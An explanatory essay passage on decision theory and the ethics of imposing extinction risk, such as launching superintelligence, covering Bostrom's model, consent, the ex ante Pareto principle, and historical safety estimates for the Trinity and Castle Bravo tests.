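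Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, though he wouldn't defend it as the whole truth. He thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that voters and governments pay far more attention to living citizens than to people who might exist thousands of years from now. His critics answered that people can care less about future generations and still care a great deal about whether there are any.

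Even a little concern for later generations justifies a longer wait. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, with no discounting. People who care only about their own life expectancy should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, and would live another 774 years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 13 years longer, which would reduce the risk to 16%.

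In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects more broadly that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores their preferences, including the wish that humanity should continue. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he would require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population.

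Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a "motte-and-bailey tactic", making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying would follow from certain assumptions. Bostrom does state his assumptions clearly and writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he presents the surgery comparison as the right description of the situation, and a reader who remembers only that comparison will think he has shown much more than he has.

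In the online discussion, Bostrom compared his analysis to medical information that could help a patient decide, regardless of who should make the decision. The comparison works less well when one operation is performed on everybody at once. A heart patient can refuse surgery without preventing the next patient from having it, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

Häggström's most alarming example is a case in which people should launch at once despite a 95% risk. It comes from the version without discounting, and it holds only if safety research makes no progress. With 3% discounting and no safety progress, people should never launch at that risk. If the risk instead fell by 10% a year, they should wait more than 15 years, with or without discounting.

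Other readers pointed out that a failed launch could leave people alive in terrible conditions. If such a failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49% under the earlier formula for losses worse than nothing. Bostrom considers the opposite possibility, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might spare some or all people, which would make a higher chance of failure acceptable.

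### Would the same sum justify killing 97%?

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. This prompted another objection. Suppose someone could give 3% of people another 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. If the survivors were chosen at random, each person could expect to live another 42 years (0.03 × 1,400), compared with 40 without the killing. The killing is therefore an improvement under the simple model, just as a 97% risk of extinction is, although most people would think it monstrous.

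The critic also made a point similar to the doubt Jones raised about his own model. Bostrom's gamble is worse than the killing in one respect, because survivors of the killing could rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations therefore has a reason to prefer the killing. If the killing is unacceptable, the critic argued, the gamble seems unacceptable too.

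Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when a launch increases life expectancy, but not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out diminishing returns and how benefits are shared, so he went on to more complicated models. He also thought there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were equally good. A lottery also gives everyone the same chance but very unequal results, which matters to some egalitarians.

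The two cases do differ on equality, because after Bostrom's gamble either everyone lives or everyone dies, so nobody gains centuries of life from other people's deaths. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, since a developer who launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. The critic replied that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk, because under them launching can still be the better choice at a 20% or 30% risk. The objection shows that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify such a gamble, though it doesn't prove that every such gamble is wrong.

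### When is the risk low enough?

The value of waiting is easiest to see in a simpler model by Binder, which Bostrom cites. In this model, people reach a good future if a launch succeeds. Until then, they face a yearly chance m of losing everything for other reasons. The launch fails with probability r, and safety work reduces r at a rate of k a year.

If people wait a little longer, they risk losing the stake before they can launch. This costs them m × (1 − r) a year, because the lost opportunity would have succeeded only with probability 1 − r. In return, the chance of failure falls by k × r a year. Waiting is better as long as its benefit exceeds its cost, so they should launch when the two are equal:

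kr = m(1 − r)

r = m/(k + m)

If k is 5%, someone whose baseline danger is 2.5% a year should launch when the risk has fallen to 2.5/7.5, or 33%. Someone whose baseline danger is 0.1% a year should wait until the risk has fallen to 0.1/5.1, or about 2%.

| Baseline danger a year | k = 1% | k = 5% | k = 10% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 71% | 33% | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
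| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

The payoff ratio doesn't appear in this formula. A bigger prize makes reaching the good future and not failing on the way more important by the same amount, so it gives no reason to hurry. Bostrom's formulas have the same upper limit on risk. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, nobody should launch immediately at a risk above that limit unless they were impatient. With a 2.5% death rate and safety improving by 5% a year, the break-even risk falls from 97% in his simplest model to about 33% once people can wait.

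These simplified figures count only the value of life after the launch. People who enjoy their present lives should wait for a lower risk, especially if the prize is modest. If success would add only 20 years to an expected 40, counting the years before the launch lowers the 33% limit to 11%.

The formula also assumes that waiting makes a launch safer. If it doesn't (k is zero), waiting only adds danger, and people who think all the value comes after the launch should go ahead at any risk short of certain failure. Someone who wants a delay therefore needs a realistic plan for using it to make the launch safer, and a way to keep the baseline from getting worse during it.

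### Two baselines

The 2.5% yearly danger in Bostrom's model is one person's chance of dying. Humanity's yearly chance of extinction is far lower. If it were 0.1%, humanity's expected future would be 1,000 years, and Growiec and Prettner think humanity would last for thousands of years without AI. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival will therefore use a much lower figure than someone who counts only people now alive.

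Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety work lowers that risk by a relative 5% a year. On the baseline for individuals, people should launch now because the risk is already below the 33% limit, but on humanity's baseline they should wait about 46 years, until the risk is down to 2%.

| | Launch now | Wait 46 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity reaches the good future | 80% | 94% |
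| Chance that an average person alive today reaches it | 80% | 31% |

Waiting would make humanity much safer, but at the model's death rate more than two-thirds of the people now alive would die before the launch. The two sides can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about whose losses count. More research on AI risk won't settle that. The surgery comparison persuades only some people for the same reason. Each person alive today is like a patient with a fatal illness, but humanity is more like a healthy person offered a dangerous treatment that might make them much better off.

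A government that fears for its own survival may fall between the two. If it sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, it will launch once the risk falls to 17%, far above humanity's limit of 2%. Safety research can then have the perverse effect of hastening the launch. If a new technique cut the risk from 25% to 15%, the government would launch straight away instead of waiting. Humanity would still be better off than with a launch at 17%, but it would lose the chance to persuade the government to wait for something safer.

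The individual baseline could also change. Bostrom points out that a treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence would let people wait much longer. If they were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, though it is the most obvious alternative to an early launch. In reply to a different reader, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said that it has been slow so far.

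If medicine alone could bring mortality down to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, an individual's yearly risk of dying would be about 0.07%. With k at 5%, that person should wait until the launch risk was below 1.5%, which is slightly stricter than the 2% limit for humanity. Most of the conflict between the two baselines would disappear, because people could wait for a safer launch and still expect to live to see it.

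## Whose agreement is needed, and can they give it?

Suppose a government can take a bet that has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth and will otherwise make every life a tenth better. If an ordinary life counts as 1 and death as 0, each person's expected value rises from 1 to 0.99 × 1.1, or about 1.09. The government might claim that people agree to the bet, and it could mean any of four things:

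- Every person has said yes.
- Most people want the bet.
- Everyone would say yes if they were well informed and thought about it carefully.
- The bet improves every person's prospects, whatever they think of it.

In a hospital, it is easy to distinguish actual consent, presumed consent, the patient's interests and a majority vote. A surgeon with a signed form has the patient's actual consent. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger relies on what the stranger would probably have said, or on what is good for them. Neither surgeon would put the decision to a vote of the other patients. These distinctions are harder to draw when a civilisation makes the bet because, as with Bostrom's launch, nobody can opt out.

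### Why not give everyone a veto?

If people could impose risks only on those who had agreed, ordinary life would stop. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates", in which any resident of a town could forbid a stranger to drive there, and the stranger could forbid the residents to heat their houses with coal.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick met the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which starts from strong individual rights. If killing someone violates their rights, it is unclear how high a risk of death can be imposed on them without violating those rights. A cut-off such as one in a million would allow driving, but Nozick objects, in a passage Hansson quotes, that people who believe in such rights think stealing even a pin violates them. Since they set no minimum size for certain harms, they have no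 obvious basis for setting a minimum probability for uncertain ones.

Nozick imagined a place without a state, where one large protection agency serves most people and a few prefer to enforce their rights themselves (*The Essential Robert Nozick*, Fraser Institute, 2023). Private enforcement exposes the neighbours to open conflict, or at least to the fear of it, so Nozick argued that the agency may forbid it but must compensate the people it stops. By the same reasoning, a community could forbid someone to take a dangerous bet and might then owe them compensation for the lost opportunity.

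Another approach lets people take risks as long as they compensate whoever gets hurt. BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) argues that nobody can compensate a person for their own death. People who know that others may harm them at any moment might also live in fear, and nobody compensates them for that fear if no harm follows.

Any compensation would have to be paid before the bet, since extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Jones values a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person. At that price, buying the agreement of eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, roughly seven times what the world produces in a year. Jones's figure is for Americans, and people in poorer countries might accept less. But some people wouldn't agree at any price, and if the bet required everyone's actual consent, any one of them could stop it.

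A veto can also put people in danger. If the bet might remove a serious threat to humanity, the people whom that threat would kill haven't agreed to forgo the bet. Hansson notes that requiring actual consent can't settle the choice when every option carries some risk and everyone claims a right to be free of the risks that others prefer.

Hansson proposes a different rule. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that is fair and works to the advantage of each person exposed. A larger total gain is not enough, because one group could then bear all the danger for another group's benefit. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it is too strict, since a stranger's driving does nothing for the people on the pavement, although they do gain from a system in which they may drive too. Because the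 system must be fair, workers who bear nearly all of a society's danger can object even if they are slightly better off than they would be on their own.

Driving passes Hansson's test because everyone can have the same right to drive. But if each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently took one bet with a 1% chance of human extinction, humanity would have only a 14% chance of surviving them all. A country that takes such a bet alone is therefore claiming a right that it couldn't safely grant to others. A single bet that all countries take together could pass the test, provided they share the gains fairly.

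### What would informed people agree to?

Many philosophers replace actual consent with the consent that reasonable people would give. Confused or stubborn people then have no veto, but Hansson doubts that reasonable people would agree, because they follow different rules for dealing with risk.

In the table based on Jones's value of life, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a 27.7% risk of death for someone with γ = 1 and a 7.6% risk for someone with γ = 3. If the risk is 10%, the first person would accept the bet and the second would refuse, although they agree on every fact. A theorist can avoid this disagreement by assuming that everyone follows the same rule. But then, as Hansson observes, the rule determines the answer, and asking what people would consent to adds nothing.

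### A bet in everyone's interest

A less demanding standard, the ex ante Pareto principle, depends only on people's prospects. It requires choosing an option if that option gives every person a higher expected utility than any other option does. The government's bet meets this standard because it raises everyone's expected value from 1 to 1.09.

Johann Frick defends a view of this kind in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). He is a contractualist, someone who thinks an action is right only if it can be justified to each person separately. Contractualists don't let many people's small gains add up to outweigh one person's great loss. They would save one person from death rather than any number of people from a mild headache.

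Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the example on which much of Frick's case rests. A virus will kill a million children unless someone vaccinates them, and three vaccines are possible:

- One saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- One gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- One fully protects 999,000 children and leaves 1,000 to die, and the doctors know which 1,000.

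Frick rejects the vaccine with known victims, because nobody could justify it to those children. He accepts the one with a 0.1% risk, although about 1,000 children will die then too. He starts with one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the one that paralyses her leg. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true of every other child. Afterwards, the doctors could tell any child's parents that they had done what was best for that child, given what they knew.

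The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the ex ante Pareto principle has surprisingly strong consequences. Suppose a planner obeys it and also ranks gambles by the expected value of some measure of social welfare. That measure must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

social welfare = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + a constant

Each person's weight is fixed, so the planner can't give people extra weight because they are badly off. If the weights are equal, the weighted sum is the utilitarian's total. Someone who rejects that total has to give up either the principle or the planner's way of ranking gambles.

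### Two children and two medicines

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) rejects the principle in some cases. In its example, a stranger, Teresa, can prevent two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, from going blind. One medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight (utility 0.8). The other medicine restores one child's sight completely (utility 1) and leaves the other child's severely impaired (utility 0.65). Each child has an even chance of the better outcome.

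The gamble has an expected utility of 0.825 for each child, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But if Teresa knew whether Adam or Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake, because she cares particularly about whoever ends up worst off. So she knows what she would choose with full information even though she doesn't have it, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it is irrational for her to choose anything else.

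The example also helps explain Harsanyi's theorem. Teresa thinks each possible result of the gamble is worse than equal sight for both children. If she ranks gambles by expected social welfare, she must also rank an even chance of those two results as worse, so she has to reject the gamble even though it gives each child better prospects.

Frick's justification to each child, that the doctors did what was best for them, relies on the approval of a guardian who doesn't know what will happen. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that such approval counts for little. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the unlucky one but his guardian didn't know, she couldn't excuse the gamble by saying the guardian had wanted it.

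Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve chose children partly to avoid questions of autonomy, but they tentatively extend the argument to adults. An adult's preference for a gamble may also come from not knowing how it will turn out, and respect for autonomy requires deferring to people only on choices they have a right to make. Adam and Bill have no right to choose between the medicines, because the medicines belong to Teresa. But if Adam and Bill have each appointed the same person to pursue their expected interests, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that this person may have good reason to do what both prefer.

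That exception matters for governments, which are partly their citizens' agents. In 2009 an American task force advised against routine breast screening for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have saved some of these women from an early death. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should care about each woman's prospects, as her agent would, but also about how the worst off fare in the end.

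A drawback of this position is that Teresa could refuse Adam and Bill the gamble for the sake of whichever of them would have lost, even if both, as informed adults, asked for it. Cibinel argues in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* that, given plausible assumptions, people who want only to promote welfare end up overriding a unanimous preference, even when everyone is rational and cares only about their own welfare.

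### Should it matter that nobody knows the victims?

Rüger has another objection to Frick's view. Suppose the doctors have tested the million children and found that a vaccine will fail in exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer fault has destroyed the record of which ones. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, so Frick's argument for the risky vaccine applies here too. But on Frick's view, giving the same vaccine would become wrong if the doctors recovered the names. Rüger can't see why losing the names should make it permissible.

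In a more dramatic version, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which will stop the bullets but crack and disfigure the people inside. Disfigurement lowers a person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would spare her life, because 25 smaller harms don't outweigh a death.

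If the boxes are instead opaque, nobody knows who is where, and each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore favours killing whoever is in the ordinary box. A defender could reply that every hostage, if asked, would choose this out of self-interest. That is true, and it is a real justification to offer the person who dies, but the reply also allows someone to make a killing acceptable by deliberately not finding out who the victim is.

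*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* examines a related weakness in the principle. As usually stated, it isn't fully defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. "Zeta" has a 1 in 26 chance of dying when the villain shoots at the ordinary box, while "the person in the ordinary box" is certain to die, and they may be the same woman. The paper favours a stricter reading, on which an option must be better for everyone however we describe them. The principle then no longer recommends the shot at the ordinary box.

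### Eight billion separate risks, or one

The government's bet would kill either everyone or no one. A second bet might give each of the world's eight billion people a separate 1% chance of death and make life 10% better for the survivors. Each person's expected value is again 1.09, so someone who considers only their own prospects has the same reason to accept either bet.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
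|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that anyone dies | Practically 100% | 1% |
| Chance that humanity ends | Practically zero | 1% |

The ex ante Pareto principle supports both bets. So does Harsanyi's equally weighted sum, as long as it includes only people alive now, because average total welfare is the same for both.

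Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument applies very differently to the two bets. With separate risks, almost exactly 80 million people will die. Someone with full information would have a list of their names, and most people would refuse to kill everyone on such a list to make other lives a tenth better. Since they would refuse whatever names were on the list, they should refuse without seeing it.

The argument from full information doesn't settle whether to take a bet when everyone shares the same risk. In 99% of cases, anyone with full information would know that the bet harms nobody and would take it. In the other 1%, they would know that everyone dies and would refuse. Nobody can tell in advance which they would learn. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say explicitly that the argument has no force when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

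Other objections to ex ante reasoning also weaken when everyone shares a single risk. The stricter reading of the Pareto principle rules out separate risks because "the first person to die" would be worse off. With a shared risk, each person has a 99% chance of a better life, however they are described. Contractualists who look at outcomes rather than prospects reject Frick's risky vaccine because it is practically certain to kill at least one child, but the shared bet will probably kill nobody.

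Losing other people is also less likely under the shared risk. Someone with a hundred close friends and relatives has a 63% chance of losing at least one of them if the risks are separate, but a 1% chance if the risk is shared. In the shared case, the person would die with them and not be left to grieve.

So the main arguments against relying on people's prospects count against the bet that humanity would survive, but not against the bet that could end humanity. This is awkward for the many people who think the shared risk is worse. Their reasons must concern something other than what happens to each person now alive.

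The largest difference is in how many people would never be born. Eighty million deaths would cancel little more than a year's growth in the world's population, which could then recover. If the shared bet fails, no one else is ever born. Suppose humanity would otherwise have had another 800 billion people, about 6,000 years of births at today's rate. A 1% chance of extinction then means 8 billion fewer future lives on average, a hundred times the average number of deaths among the living. People who hold an impersonal view will think this loss decisive, but those who count only existing people will give it no weight.

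Even the second person might accept that asking people differs from calculating their prospects in another way. The government would hear about wishes that go beyond self-interest only if it asked. Most people want their languages, institutions and unfinished work to outlast them, and some would give up part of their own life expectancy for that. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's measure of utility deliberately includes only self-interest, so a bet can improve everyone's prospects on that measure even if everyone would rather refuse it for humanity's sake.

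Hansson gives a further reason to distinguish the two bets. A government that expects 400 road deaths a year without compulsory seat belts and 300 with them can be fairly sure that the belts will save about 100 lives, because chance evens out over many accidents. He points out that chance does not even out in this way for a nuclear war or an ecological disaster that threatens all human life. A planner who accepts 80 million separate deaths knows what the outcome will be, while one who accepts the shared risk gets either no deaths or the loss of everything.

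It may also matter whether the 1% is an objective risk or only reflects the experimenters' ignorance. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that people's complaints should weaken only when the objective risk is lower, not because people don't know what will happen. If the laws of nature already settle whether an experiment is deadly, its objective risk is arguably either 0 or 100%, and the 1% describes only the experimenters' ignorance. On this view, if the experiment is deadly, everyone has a full-strength complaint against it, but nobody deciding beforehand could know whether they do.

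### People who cannot answer

About two billion people are under 15. Parents can agree to an operation on a child's behalf, but they are usually expected to decide according to the child's own interest. A parent deciding for a child about the government's bet would therefore have to set aside what they want from it themselves. They may want a great deal from it if, like the older people in Bostrom's model, they have few years left.

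Guardians also normally decide for one child at a time, and other guardians can decide differently. But a parent who refuses a shared bet on their daughter's behalf can't keep her out of it. At most, the parents of two billion children could cast extra votes for them.

Future people cannot be asked, but the deeper problem is that the decision affects which of them will exist. Any large bet changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive if the government bet and won would be different from those alive if it refused. Someone who would have existed only after a refusal loses everything if the government bets, even if it wins. A rule that every possible person must benefit would therefore forbid the bet, but it would also forbid refusing it, along with nearly every other large policy.

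A trustee could speak for future people as a group, considering how many there will be and how well they will live rather than whether a particular person gains. In the government's bet, the trustee would weigh a 1% chance of losing the whole group against a 99% chance of making their lives a tenth better. If the improvement lasted for ever and would not have happened otherwise, a trustee who went by expected value would accept. If it would have happened anyway within a century, the gain would be almost nothing and the trustee would refuse. The choice depends on how good the future would be without the bet, as did the size of the payoff required, and nobody's consent can establish that.

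### What do people choose?

Laboratory experiments can at least show whether people understand such bets. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one paid 1p half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing, and a 5% chance of "extinction". After extinction, participants still had to play the remaining rounds but could earn nothing more.

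Of 196 people who signed up, 157 passed the comprehension and attention checks. Ninety of them played the Keep version, in which extinction ended their future earnings but they kept what they had already won. The other 67 played the Lose version, in which they lost their past winnings as well. Everyone knew the probabilities, practised for 20 rounds and received a fixed $1.50 on top of their winnings.

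A player who wants to maximise expected winnings should take risks only while less than 85p is at stake. A risky choice pays 4.75p on average and a safe one 0.5p, a difference of 4.25p. But the risky choice also carries a 5% chance of extinction, which costs the player, on average, 5% of the stake. At 85p, that expected loss is 4.25p, which cancels the gain from taking the risk.

In the Keep version, the stake is only what the player could still win, which is large at the start and shrinks. The best plan is to play safe for 56 rounds and then take every risk, which leaves only 10% of players alive at the end. In the Lose version, the stake also includes past winnings. It starts at about 50p and grows with each success, so the player should take risks at first and soon turn cautious. With that strategy, 67% survive.

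| | Keep | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of risky choices at round 50 | 47% | 10% |
| Participants who survived | 23% | 57% |
| Survivors under the best strategy | 10% | 67% |

Participants in the Keep version took more risks as the end approached, and those in the Lose version took fewer. Significantly more Keep participants survived than would have with the best strategy, so they were too cautious if they aimed to win as much as possible. In the Lose version, the difference from the best strategy was small enough to be due to chance. This close match surprised Maier and colleagues, because nobody can work out the best Lose strategy without a computer. They hadn't at first suspected that it would start with risks and grow steadily safer.

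The results are encouraging about people's understanding. Earlier research had suggested that people focus on the choice in front of them and neglect the future earnings they put at risk, which would have made them reckless in the Keep version. But we can learn little from the experiment about how much risk people would accept for their species. The stakes were pence, the $1.50 was a reserve that nobody could lose, and participants gambled only with their own money. They also knew the exact odds and could experience extinction in practice rounds, whereas, as Maier and colleagues note, nobody has any experience of real human extinction.

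In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a "Faust parameter". It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

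If refusing is safe, a break-even risk of 2% means that the answers would make humanity's future about 2% better. A 2% risk of extinction would also mean 160 million deaths on average among people now alive. Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger from AI, but he explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had meant the risk he would accept. He then gave a separate estimate of around 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and put the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at least as high.

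A person can sincerely be willing to accept a certain level of risk and still have no authority to impose it on others. Many people care less than Aaronson does about quantum gravity or the Riemann hypothesis, and would accept no risk to learn the answers. If everyone has to agree, humanity can take only as much risk as the least willing person would accept.

### Can a large majority decide instead?

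When critics ask who gave AI companies the right to release their systems, Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power or cars, none of which was put to a vote. He adds that a ban also needs justification, because it takes away something people want and governments or social pressure must enforce it. The comparison holds only for inventions whose first failures leave people alive to make them safer, as happened with cars.

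Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population before anyone gambled with its survival. Majorities already impose some deadly risks on people who voted against them, for instance by raising speed limits. This is more tolerable partly because the losing side can win a later vote and reverse the decision, and partly because people who lose one vote usually win others, so over time they share the benefits roughly as Hansson's rule requires. If a bet risking extinction failed, there would be no later votes. Even with 90% in favour, the bet would risk the lives of 800 million people who had voted against it.

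A large majority's support still matters, because it shows that a small group isn't gambling with everyone else's lives for its own benefit. It also reveals wishes about humanity's future that a calculation of prospects would miss. If refusing the bet is also dangerous, somebody will face a risk they rejected either way, and a vote is a fairer way to decide than leaving the choice to whoever has the technology. Broad support is therefore a condition that a bet must meet, but it doesn't replace the consent of those who refused.

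Voters also have to support the bet for the right reasons. Mongin (2017) argues that unanimous preferences have no moral authority when people hold them for different reasons, and calls this "spurious unanimity". Suppose half of the voters think that a bet carries a 1% risk of extinction and will make life 10% better, while the other half think it carries a 40% risk and will make life three times as good. The first group calculates an expected value of 1.09 and the second 1.8, so everyone votes yes. If the first group is right about the benefit and the second about the risk, the expected value is 0.6 × 1.1, or 0.66, and every voter who knew this would have voted no.

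## How sure can anyone be of the odds?

Voters who accept a bet because they think it carries a 1% risk of extinction have misjudged it badly if the risk is really 40%. Every break-even calculation is open to the same error because it takes the chance of winning, p, as given. A high p is not very reassuring if it rests on calculations instead of a long record. An estimate of 99.9% could change a great deal when the calculations are checked, and it can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points but fall much further.

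### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to count this doubt as part of the risk. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. The full risk therefore has two parts:

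risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even if it is flawed, the risk of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum stays at about one in a billion. The second part is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

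A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Journals in a large medical database retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers, but one statistical model put the rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases, even though they know a mistake can kill. None of these figures measures how often safety reports in physics are wrong, but they make an error rate of one in a billion very hard to believe.

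Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.
- **Model:** someone applies a good theory to a simplified picture of the problem that leaves out something important.
- **Theory:** in the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth.

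If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for a flaw in the report raises the estimate, because the risk can hardly be any lower and almost any other value would be higher. The same allowance lowers the estimate when someone claims that a disaster is almost certain.

The doubt matters much less when the claimed risk is already large. If an argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 20% chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw adds one percentage point to the overall risk. A claimed risk of 10% rises only to 10.5%, but a claimed risk of 0.1% rises to about 1.1%, eleven times as high.

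Ord and colleagues admit that their paper might be flawed too. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the risk in their example would be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### Could the first atomic bomb have ignited the air?

In 1942 scientists working on the American atomic bomb worried that it might set off a reaction they couldn't stop. At very high temperatures, light atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the energy released might make more fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hydrogen in the oceans might react similarly. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts how J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to see Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, who drove him to a lake to discuss the danger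 in secret.

The physicist Emil Konopinski concluded that a nuclear explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere. He set out the argument with Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller in a 1946 report, after the Trinity test of July 1945. A fire keeps burning only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy as radiation, and the three physicists calculated that this loss would always exceed the energy gained from fusion. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than seemed likely.

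They were bothered that their safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, fell to only about 1.6 at very high temperatures, according to the passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. But Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their further finding that only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could heat the air that much. Even then, another form of energy loss would stop the reaction.

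The report mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but it gave no numerical probability. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The best-known figure for the risk comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that calculation had put it slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, and the historian James Hershberg gives them as three in ten million in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945,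 so the highest of these figures would mean about 7,000 deaths on average and the lowest about 700.

No known calculation supports any of the figures. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists on the bomb project at Los Alamos, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere. When Kent asked him about the number in 2000, Bethe called it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up. But Kent notes that Compton seems never to have corrected the interview. He infers that Compton probably did say something of the kind, and that Compton really thought a risk of about three in a million was at the limit of what the war justified.

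The physics was much more reliable than the number. Bethe also had an argument that didn't depend on Konopinski's calculation. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, he compared the material around an exploding bomb with the centres of ordinary stars. Stars are much hotter, so nuclear reactions there should be more frequent, yet stars burn slowly for billions of years.

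Before the test, only people inside the secret project knew about the danger, so nobody else could question the calculation or object to the risk. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets, hours beforehand, on whether it would destroy the world. The project's military head, General Leslie Groves, was displeased at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. The physicist Emilio Segrè remembered being terrified at the test that the atmosphere would catch fire. Kent could find no controversy when Compton's figure finally appeared in a popular magazine in 1959.

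### A bomb that was too big

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted an explosion equal to 4–8 million tonnes of TNT, but it produced 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

Ord and colleagues use the test as an example of a flawed model. The designers understood nuclear physics well, but they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that turned out to supply most of the energy. Although they had every reason to get the answer right, the bomb was two to four times as powerful as they had expected.

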